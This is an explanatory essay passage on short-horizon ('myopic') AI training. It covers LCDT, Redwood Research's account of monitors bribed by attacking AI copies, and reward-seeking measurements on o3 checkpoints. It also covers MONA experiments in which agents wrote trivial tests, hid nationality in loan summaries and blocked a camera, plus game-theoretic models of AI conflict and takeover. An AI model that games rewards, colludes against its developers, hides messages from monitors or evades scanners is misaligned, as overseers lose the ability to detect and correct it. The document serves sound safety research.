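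One of the post's test problems shows why this might prevent deception. An agent can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving ends the run and earns the agent 1 if the overseer is watching and 4 if not. Behaving well moves it to the next step, and behaving well to the end earns 0. Suppose one watched step is followed by ten unwatched ones. An agent that always misbehaves earns 1, while one that misbehaves with a probability of about a quarter at each step can expect about 3.1, because it usually behaves well on the watched step and misbehaves later.

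An LCDT agent assumes that its action has no effect on the overseer, so it is indifferent between actions at a watched step. At an unwatched step, it prefers to misbehave. Since it can't tell the two apart, it misbehaves straight away, and the developers find out during training.

But the same cut removes much of what makes an agent useful. The post acknowledges that an LCDT agent couldn't even ask someone to open a door, because it would assume that asking makes no difference. If a person judges its answers, it has no reason to prefer a good answer to a bad one. One commenter concludes that an agent rewarded directly by a person would become completely unresponsive to the reward, and any random behaviour would look equally good to it. The post proposes using LCDT for systems that work out what a person would do and then do it, since imitation doesn't require influencing anybody.

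The protection also depends on labelling agents correctly. If the system models a person as a collection of physical parts, none of them marked as an agent, it has no link to cut and could deceive that person. LCDT also allows long plans that don't involve other agents. An LCDT agent could start building a paperclip factory today if it already expects its future self to carry on the work.

These limits would be harmful in a dispute between AI systems. An LCDT agent running a country's air defences would assume that its actions didn't affect the other side's response, so it wouldn't predict that a move would provoke a launch. Two identical agents with a crude decision theory would defect against each other even if both could expect to gain by cooperating.

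It also isn't clear how a developer would instil either rule in a system that learns to reason through training. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* thinks ensuring an AI has a dumb decision theory would probably be about as hard as aligning it. Another doubts that rewarding short-sighted behaviour can reliably produce short-sighted reasoning, and thinks developers would need to inspect the system's internal reasoning.

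### Incentives offered from far away

The discussion so far assumes that the reward for an action is fixed by the time the episode ends. If someone can change it later, an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action may still care who will be in power next year or long afterward, because those people or systems could increase that reward.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* applies this idea to systems that mainly want to do well in training and testing. These systems often want something easy to provide, such as a high score on the current task. Developers could therefore give a system most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. But an outsider or another AI could offer the same thing in exchange for help against the developers.

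For example, a developer might use one copy of a model to monitor another. A monitor that cares only about its own reward would normally report an attack. But the attacking copy might promise to reward the monitor after taking over. The monitor might believe this promise, because the attacker would give up almost nothing by keeping it.

Redwood Research thinks that such a bargain might not need a message. Whoever ends up in power may well reward AI systems that helped earlier, because doing so would take so few resources. A capable system could foresee this and act on it. The future power might also run many simulations of the system's current situation and reward the copies that help. A system that can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations would then have a reason to help, much like the agent that doesn't know whether it is past step 1,000. Redwood Research considers all this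 plausible but quite uncertain.

How easily a distant party could bribe such a system depends on how much more the system values larger rewards. Suppose the developers will give the monitor a reward of 1 for reporting an attack if they stay in control, and the attacker promises it a reward for staying silent if the attacker wins. Suppose also that the monitor's choice doesn't affect who wins. If the monitor can't value any reward at more than 1, it should stay silent only if it thinks the attacker has a better than even chance. If it values reward in proportion to its size, without limit, a promise of 1,000 could be enough even if the attacker's chance is 0.1%. Limiting how much the system can value a reward therefore protects against bribes it is unlikely to receive, but offers little protection when it expects the developers to lose.

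This gives a system a reason to pay attention to struggles for power that a strict limit was supposed to make irrelevant. It might support whichever side it expects to win, even if it doesn't want power itself. Redwood Research suggests making continued developer control look likely and attractive to the system, and training it to respond only to incentives from its developers. Developers could also check its written reasoning for signs that it is thinking about rewards from anyone else. Redwood Research also suggests keeping no record of a monitor's work, so that nobody could return to that run later and reward it.

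Short-sighted motives may also be unstable. A company might run thousands of copies of a model that share notes and memory. If one copy picks up a long-term goal, perhaps because its task is unusually ambitious, it has a reason to spread that goal to the others. A copy that wants only its present reward has no comparable reason to preserve or spread its own motive. Redwood Research therefore warns against assuming that a system will keep the motives it has at release.

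### What the tests of real models measured

Researchers have begun to measure how strongly trained models respond to what they believe earns reward. In one example from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but stray text in the request revealed that a "grader" (a program that scores answers) rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

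A single case like this is hard to interpret, and models may distrust information that appears in a request. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

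The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured the grader gap, which is the difference in how often the two copies used the feature. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points towards the grader. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that only saw comprehensions praised might start writing them to please the user. The researchers ran similar comparisons with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation.

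They applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run meant only to improve its abilities, with no safety training. On three neutral questions of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow between early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small and fairly flat. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

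Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task that required it. In another, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. They compared two copies of the model. One had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The copies behaved similarly at the early checkpoint but very differently at the late one, so some of the late model's honesty depended on its belief that honesty earned reward.

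The method also performed reasonably well on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to cheat for reward. Its average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less. The researchers also trained three models to please either users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it had learned to please.

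These results are good evidence that training can teach a model to seek a grader's approval, but they don't show how far ahead the model plans when it does so. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal. A schemer trying to avoid retraining could therefore have as large a grader gap as a model that seeks only its present reward.

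Their method could test the horizon more directly if the documents differed about when the reward arrives. One copy could learn that graders finalise every score when the task ends, and the other could learn that graders revise scores a year later and favour work that turned out well. If the second copy consistently gave up some of its immediate score to do work that would turn out well a year later, its horizon of concern would extend well beyond the task.

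## Can a system trained short-sightedly still plan far ahead?

A system can learn to plan even if every reward in training arrives immediately. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), yet the model writes coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. People planned most of the text in the training data, so a model that predicts each next word well will reproduce much of that planning.

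Some planning also happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit", the word that line ended with. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the line ended in "habit" instead.

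Next-token training is also less short-sighted than it sounds. When a model predicts a later word badly, training adjusts both the computation at that word and the earlier computation that fed into it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares ordinary training with a version that blocks the earlier adjustments. In an artificial task, ordinary training taught the model to compute information early that was useful only later. There was less evidence of this on natural text, though it increased with model size.

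A couplet is only a few words long. For longer work, such as a programming project, a designer who wants sensible plans from an agent with a short horizon needs another source of foresight. In MONA, Google DeepMind's method, the overseer provides it.

### How MONA rewards foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the largest discounted return, which includes later rewards. MONA favours the action with the largest sum of two rewards that both belong to the current step:

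rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward from the environment. The second, rᴬ, is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If an agent is booking a trip, opening an airline's website achieves nothing by itself, but an overseer can see why it helps and approve of it. The agent learns to take useful early steps without receiving credit for the finished booking.

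The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward only by combining two or more steps. For example, it might disable a sensor in one step and exploit the gap in another. Under ordinary training, the later reward reinforces disabling the sensor. Under MONA, disabling it earns only the approval it gets at the time, and an overseer who sees no reason for it will probably give it a low score, even without working out what the agent could do next.

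This protection depends on the overseer not using the action's observed results. If the overseer waits and approves of whatever turned out well, the agent will also be rewarded for any successful hack. The overseer can take as long as they like to decide, and could even commission a research project, but they have to judge whether the action seems good rather than try it and score the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's effect on incentives as a theorem. They draw a diagram of how quantities influence one another, and say that an agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting it directly. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state of the environment and every later reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof follows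 the diagram's arrows from the MONA agent's action to later states, and from there to rewards that don't count towards that action.

The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, so it has a reason to make the overseer think well of a bad action. The theorem describes what the training objective favours, but a trained system may still acquire goals that outlast training.

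### Writing tests for its own program

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This setup imitates work that people can't fully check, where they rely on an AI system to help define success.

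Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores for ordinary training and MONA. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the tests with what the program earned afterwards. The tests' score had a tenth of the weight of the program's. Suppose a thorough set of tests scores 0.9 and a trivial set scores 0.8, and that the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 and the trivial tests earn 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08, so the agent is trained towards trivial tests. Under MONA, the thorough tests earn more, 0.09 against 0.08.

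After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents earned more of the reward developers could observe, but the MONA agents' programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

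Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues had to make it perform worse before they could see any improvement. They told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" whose task was to write an incorrect solution. They think this affected learning in subtle ways.

It also isn't obvious why MONA avoided trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that he thought the scoring model probably preferred more comprehensive tests, even though its instructions concerned correctness. The team didn't try a scorer that ignored coverage completely. Lindner expected an agent trained with one to keep roughly its original habits, because nothing would push it towards trivial tests. Filan was less confident, since trivial tests are the shortest to write. MONA removes the later reward for preparing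 a hack, but if the scorer rates the preparation as highly as honest work, whether the agent does it depends a great deal on what the model tends to try first.

### Hiding information in a loan application

A second experiment tested whether an agent would pass itself a hidden message. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and summarised it without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that alluded to nationality.

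The researchers built the data so that cheating would earn more reward. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70% of cases. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored well above this while the monitor raised almost no objections. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the agent described as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Its performance fell sharply when they swapped nationalities across the applications without changing the correct decisions, which confirmed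 that it was using nationality. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap made little difference to them. The researchers ran the training five times for each method.

The experiment is good evidence that training on final results can teach a model to send itself hidden messages, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned reward, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality.

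### Blocking a camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple simulated world instead of a language model. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes boxes into a hole, earning 1 for each box and losing 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should deliver only one. But it can use a box to block the camera's view and then push both in. An honest route that takes 8 steps would earn 0.92, while a hack that takes 20 would earn 1.80.

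To set the approval scores, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best way to play under a corrected reward that penalised the second box. They then scored each action by how well an agent playing that way could do afterwards. This method required knowing in advance what good behaviour looked like. With this approval and a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera.

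The researchers then added random errors to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The one-step agent failed at the task more often. A somewhat longer horizon could make up for the errors, and even with large errors the researchers found horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking. When they removed the approval altogether, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval.

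The researchers also trained neural networks on the task. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary training ended with the hack in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. When they started MONA training from a network that always hacked, the network unlearned the hack. This suggests that MONA doesn't succeed only by keeping networks from trying the hack, since a network that already hacked would then have continued.

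Independent evidence is much weaker. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* confirms those percentages using data that Google DeepMind released, not a full new training run. Its new experiments replace the ideal overseer with simple statistical models trained to predict whether an action belongs to intended behaviour or to the hack. None of the agents trained this way hacked as heavily as those trained ordinarily. The best one never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. We don't know whether longer training would have made it competent, taught it to hack, or both.

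Farquhar and colleagues also ran an inconclusive experiment with two agents. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the winner of each auction kept the difference between its private limit and the price it paid. Each agent was sure to have the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary agents, trained on the whole series, to take turns winning at a very low price. MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, bid up to their limits as predicted, but the ordinary agents ended up doing the same. During training, the ordinary agents tried several ways of colluding, including encoding their limits in the size of their bids, but never settled on one. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. We therefore have little direct evidence about how MONA changes the way agents treat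 one another.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer who is unsure what an action will lead to might reasonably want to find out. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers passed each summary to a separate model that stayed fixed during training, and used the reward from that model's decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained one step at a time, but the hack reappeared. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. It didn't need to coordinate with its future self, because it could exploit the other model's reactions.

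Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent can't use plans that the overseer couldn't complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
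| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without revealing that a hack causes it |
| Finishes the task and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing the hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and uses the score | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and uses the score | Training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

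The experiments described earlier mostly used the second method. With the third, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in the loan task and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it would succeed. The third method would still be tempting for important decisions, because people normally want the best forecast they can get.

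Filan found that in such cases, an overseer who doesn't foresee the hack won't reward the steps that prepare for it, and one who understands the hack will disapprove. The danger arises when the overseer can tell that an action will lead to a good result but not that the result depends on something bad. In Filan's example, an AI system sets up a company structure, and the overseer can see that it will make money but not that the profits will come from misconduct.

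Lindner thought that people who imagined what would happen next would rarely expect a task to succeed without foreseeing how, though he agreed that a prediction market could put them in that position. His reply is more persuasive for ordinary office work than for delegation. When an agent hands a task to a contractor or another AI system, the overseer may have good reason to expect success but no practical way to foresee the methods.

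Filan raised a related objection with Lindner, which Richard Ngo had made in 2020. If people approve of an action because they imagine where it leads, an agent that maximises approval could plan far ahead to make the imagined future attractive. For example, it might open a book in a way that makes the reader expect a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda for AI. Lindner agreed that the best possible agent under MONA's reward might behave like this. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because training makes small changes and each one would have to earn more approval than honest work. This is a reasonable expectation for systems that start out without such plans, but a system that already has a long-term goal could look for these opportunities deliberately.

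### What can happen within one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the coding experiment, both kinds of agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Flattery can also be a one-step hack, because a chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply.

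Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because the agent has fewer options within one step and less opportunity to lead people into unfamiliar situations. This depends on the size of the step. An overseer can probably judge one web request, but a step in which the agent writes 10,000 lines of code leaves room for a lot of planning. The researchers advise keeping each step safely below the size the agent would need to cause unacceptable harm. They acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

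Looking slightly further ahead can make an agent's plans worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 along one path and −1, 10 and −100 along the other would have this effect. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the better path by luck, while the two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the worse one. An agent has to look three steps ahead to compare the full totals.

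For the same reason, the researchers can't prove that a short horizon rules out hacks that take many steps. The first step of a hack might happen to look good on its own, and the agent would then be in a position to finish the hack. They consider an agent that gets there by accident much less dangerous than one that searches for hacks on purpose.

### Long projects under short reviews

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about long projects in *Scheming AIs*. A system that cares only about a short episode could still work towards a distant result if its supervisors rewarded the right steps along the way. A bricklayer who wants only today's wages will lay sound foundations for a building that takes ten years if the foreman pays for sound foundations. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants to make money over the next year. It could review its AI system's work every week, so that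 no episode lasted longer than a week.

Carlsmith has doubts about this as well. The approach works only if supervisors can tell at the time whether the work serves the long-term aim. A foreman can inspect foundations the same day, but a company may not know for months whether it chose the right product. If the weekly reviewers prefer confident plans to sound ones, the system will keep producing confident plans all year, whether or not they are sound.

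An agent trained this way can still become better than its supervisors. Suppose an expert would make a move that leads to a score of 5 but, when shown a different move, recognises that it would allow a score of 7. An agent that imitates the expert gets 5, but one that chooses the move with the highest approval gets at least 7. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals what the expert would go on to score, and training works perfectly, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation. If the approval instead reflects the best possible play from then on, the agent plays optimally. Both proofs rely on the overseer's estimates being exact, which they never would be in business or diplomacy.

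Lindner expects the gap between judging ideas and inventing them to be large enough to matter. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it, so an agent trained on his approval might become a better researcher than he is. He doesn't claim that MONA could match everything that training on outcomes might achieve with a well-specified reward.

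The usual example of what MONA would lose is "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the loss would be smaller, because commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, and many of the new openings that programs discovered start to make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead. Filan suggested measuring the loss, which people have so far mostly argued about, by training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur and seeing how far it could surpass its overseer.

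### The cost of judging every step

The user of a myopic agent has to decide which actions deserve credit, as Leike and colleagues pointed out, and this can take a lot of work. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks of 200 steps each. Checking the results automatically produces 10,000 scores, but MONA needs two million judgements of future usefulness, one for each step. A language model can supply them, as it did in the coding experiment, but the agent will then be trained on that model's mistakes.

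MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary training, which maximises that reward. Whether this is a real loss depends on how well the reward measures what developers want. In the coding experiment it was a poor measure, and MONA produced the better programs. For a game with clear rules or a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the reward is a very good measure, so MONA would mostly reduce performance.

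Developers can also compromise by letting an agent optimise reward over a fixed number of steps and using approval for everything after that. Results from the camera experiment suggest that increasing the number of steps improves performance but makes hacking more likely. When the researchers changed the task so that blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon before it started to hack. But to choose the horizon this way, a developer needs to know how many steps the shortest serious hack takes, and usually won't.

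Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could probably notice and correct reward hacking. They recommended improving monitoring first, except when a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

In their example, an agent trained to make money with a computer discovers that it can send people ransomware. A scanner detects the malicious code, and the developers penalise the agent each time. Under ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, because it doesn't look more useful to the overseer. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive.

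Since then, developers have been trying to build agents for longer jobs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, examined more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding steps that even a perfect agent would need. Success fell sharply as tasks got longer, and poor planning and forgotten instructions accounted for a larger share of the failures. More capable models now exist and can probably handle longer tasks. But part of the problem is that errors compound over many steps, which is still true for newer models. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 85% of eight-step tasks but only 20% of 80-step tasks.

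An overseer who judges each step could correct some of these faults directly. In one failure that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished copying the data. Anyone watching could object to the deletion immediately. But if the agent makes a reasonable-looking choice at step 10 that causes trouble at step 70, the overseer may not foresee the trouble any better than the agent does. Training on the final result would penalise that choice even if nobody understood how it caused the trouble. Longer jobs therefore make outcome-based training more attractive to developers, but they also give an agent more steps in which to prepare a hack.

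The attack on Hugging Face weakens one of the reasons for waiting, because it suggests that reward hacking can already do serious harm outside the developer's computers. Under MONA, a passing score that arrived days later wouldn't reinforce a break-in. But METR's investigation didn't cover training, so we can't tell whether a different training method would have prevented the attack.

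## Does a short horizon make conflict with others more or less likely?

Suppose training did produce an agent that cares only about the near future. Whether this makes it more likely to fight depends on the reason for fighting. It has less reason than a patient agent to avoid breaking a deal or seizing property for immediate gain, because it ignores any later retaliation. But it has no reason to fight if the only motive is fear of what a rival will be able to do in ten years.

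### Cooperation under the threat of retaliation

In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

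Repeating the game can change this, because each player can threaten to defect for ever if the other defects once. For a player with discount factor δ, cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is worth at least as much if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A myopic player, with δ = 0, always defects.

Milder threats sustain cooperation only if the players are more patient. Punishing a defection by defecting for ever is dangerous, since one misunderstanding ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. But a player facing tit-for-tat could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 in turn, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least two-thirds.

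Like the risk of shutdown, a chance that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. At δ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of ending after each round, the next round counts only 0.45 times as much as the current one, so even a fairly patient player defects.

A known last round makes cooperation even harder. Selfish players will defect in it whatever happened before, because nobody can retaliate afterward. They therefore can't use the last round to punish defection in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, works back to the first round. An agent that gives equal weight to reward in every round of a 100-round episode may therefore defect from the start, if both players know when the episode ends and expect each other to reason this way.

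A myopic agent can still cooperate if the penalty for defecting arrives within its planning horizon. A fine of more than 2 points in the same round makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. A myopic agent also has no reason to retaliate when doing so harms itself, because the benefit of deterring a rival comes later. This could keep a conflict from escalating, but it also means that the agent's threats won't deter anyone who understands how it works.

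### Bandits who settle and bandits who move on

A similar calculation applies when one side is too strong for the other to punish. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits, who take everything and leave, with a stationary bandit, who settles in one place and rules it. The stationary bandit does better by taking a regular share, because people who expect to lose everything produce little. Olson called the stationary bandit's stake in other people's output an "encompassing interest".

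Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the argument to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc for making paperclips, and people own the zinc. In each period it can take everything, for a payoff of S, or tax people, for a smaller payoff of T. After it has taken everything, people produce less, so it gets only s in each later period. Taxing is worth T/(1 − δ), while stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The system therefore taxes if

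δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If stealing yields 100 at first and 10 afterwards, and taxing yields 30, the threshold rises to about 0.78.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for people occurs only when they can't impose credible sanctions, they can't escape to a rival system, and the superintelligence is myopic. The protection that sanctions and escape provide also depends on the system's patience. In the version of the model with rival systems, people who lose everything flee to a rival that takes less. The prospect of losing their future output deters theft only if the system is patient enough to satisfy the same inequality. A myopic system takes everything first, and people flee afterwards. Escape limits how long their losses last, but it can't help anyone who died in the first attack.

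Sanctions have a similar weakness. In Thompson's model the penalty is part of the same exchange as the theft, so the system always takes it into account. If a court or a government took a year to respond, a system that cared only about the current week would ignore the penalty.

A long-lived system can still care only about the near future. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because people could back it up and it would have no natural lifespan, so most of its existence would lie in the future. But Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent could run for centuries while trying to maximise only the current episode's reward. Thompson's argument therefore gives little reassurance about a system that its designers have deliberately made myopic.

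The model also assumes that people remain worth keeping. Thompson defends this by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the system could produce zinc more efficiently than people, its time might be worth more on harder problems, so it would leave zinc production to people. Comparative advantage explains why both sides could gain from trade, but not why the stronger side would leave the weaker one with the land and energy it needs to live. Suppose that, after taking everything, the system could replace people with machines and earn 40 per period, compared with 30 from taxing them. Stealing would then be better at every value of δ, and a patient system would gain more from it than an impatient one.

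In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one opportunity to take anything, and people respond by producing just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance. If trading is worth E to the system and ignoring people is worth I, the system will pay in advance when its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least I/E. With E = 6 and I = 3, the threshold is 0.5. A system too myopic to meet the threshold would ignore people, who would be poor but alive. People's threat to produce less protects only what they have yet to produce, so the system could still take existing mines, farmland and power stations.

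Even when patience prevents theft, the result may still be catastrophic. Thompson describes the patient system as a "rational autocrat" and accepts that it might enslave people, looking after their health and education only as far as this increased their output.

### When a patient party attacks first

In the prisoner's dilemma and Thompson's model, patience helps because fighting or stealing now makes the future worse for the aggressor. But patience makes conflict more likely when waiting would make the future worse. *Conflict*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, lists shifts in relative power among the reasons that AI systems might fight instead of negotiating, because such shifts can make it worthwhile to attack first. A party that is losing strength may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Its rival could promise to treat it generously later, but would have little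 reason to keep that promise after becoming stronger. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell are well known for explaining preventive wars this way.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 per period. A would win a war with a probability of 0.6 now, but only 0.3 from the next period on. The winner keeps the prize for good, but the war destroys 10% of it, leaving 0.9 per period. For A, war now is worth

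0.6 × 0.9/(1 − δ) = 0.54/(1 − δ)

If A waits, B can give it at most the whole prize this period. After that, B only needs to offer what A could expect from fighting once it is weaker, which is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 per period. So waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.27δ/(1 − δ) to A, and A prefers war when δ is above 0.46/0.73, or about 0.63. The next table shows how much B would have to give A this period to prevent the war.

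| A's discount factor | Payment needed now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 2.97 |

A myopic A will agree not to fight in return for just over half of one period's prize. At δ = 0.9, A would demand nearly three times what B can offer. Both would do better under a binding 60–40 split in every period, with A getting 0.6 instead of 0.54 and B getting 0.4 instead of 0.36. They fight because B can't commit to honouring the split later.

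The threshold depends on how hard B bargains. If the two shared equally what they saved by not fighting, A could later expect 0.32 per period, and the threshold would rise to about 0.68. A also attacks only if the shift in power is large. If A's chance of winning fell only from 0.6 to 0.55, with the savings still shared equally, A would never attack, however patient it was.

A has less reason to start a more destructive war. If B still bargains as hard as it can, the threshold is 0.82 when war destroys half the prize and 0.97 when it destroys 90%. With equal sharing, A would not attack in either case. This is somewhat reassuring about catastrophic wars, since patience gives a party a reason to attack mainly when it expects to win with modest losses. But it may be wrong about that, as governments often have been, and an AI system might not count harm to people as a loss.

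Patience can lead to conflict even when power wouldn't shift by itself. In *Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?* (1996), the economists Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos consider rivals who become stronger in the future by winning resources now. The more these rivals care about the future, the harder they fight. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas argued in 2000 that a party might also prefer war to an armed peace because victory could permanently weaken its rival and save the cost of arming against it every year.

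An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 falls between the two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.63, so it would be patient enough to cooperate in the first game but not patient enough to start a preventive war in the second. This doesn't show that such an agent would be safe, because the thresholds come from different games with invented payoffs. If the payoff for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma were 2 instead of 1, cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.67, and no value would avoid both problems. A real agent could face both kinds of situation with the same rival, and its designers wouldn't know the payoffs in advance.

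### When only one side is short-sighted

The effect of shortening one agent's horizon depends on which side of the dispute that agent is on. In the example of the power shift, a myopic A accepts 0.54 now and gets 0.27 per period from then on. Suppose A's owners have a discount factor of 0.9. They would value this deal at 2.97 and the war at 5.4. A's myopia prevents the war by making A accept a deal that its owners would have fought to avoid. Bystanders might welcome this, but the owners would have a reason to replace A with a more patient agent.

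Now suppose that B, the side gaining strength, is the myopic one. A patient B would give up this period's whole prize to secure its later advantage, but a myopic B considers only what it can get now. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to it this period, so it won't give A more than 0.64. A demands more than this, and so goes to war, once its own δ is above about 0.27, compared with 0.63 when B is patient. Myopia in the declining side has the opposite effect, because it makes that side easier to satisfy.

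A far-sighted party can also take advantage of a short-sighted one without fighting. For example, suppose a myopic agent manages ten servers, each earning 1 per step. A rival offers 1.1 for permanent control of one server. The agent accepts, because 1.1 is more than the server would earn in that step, and it accepts the same offer at every later step until it has no servers. The rival has paid 11 in total and now earns 10 per step.

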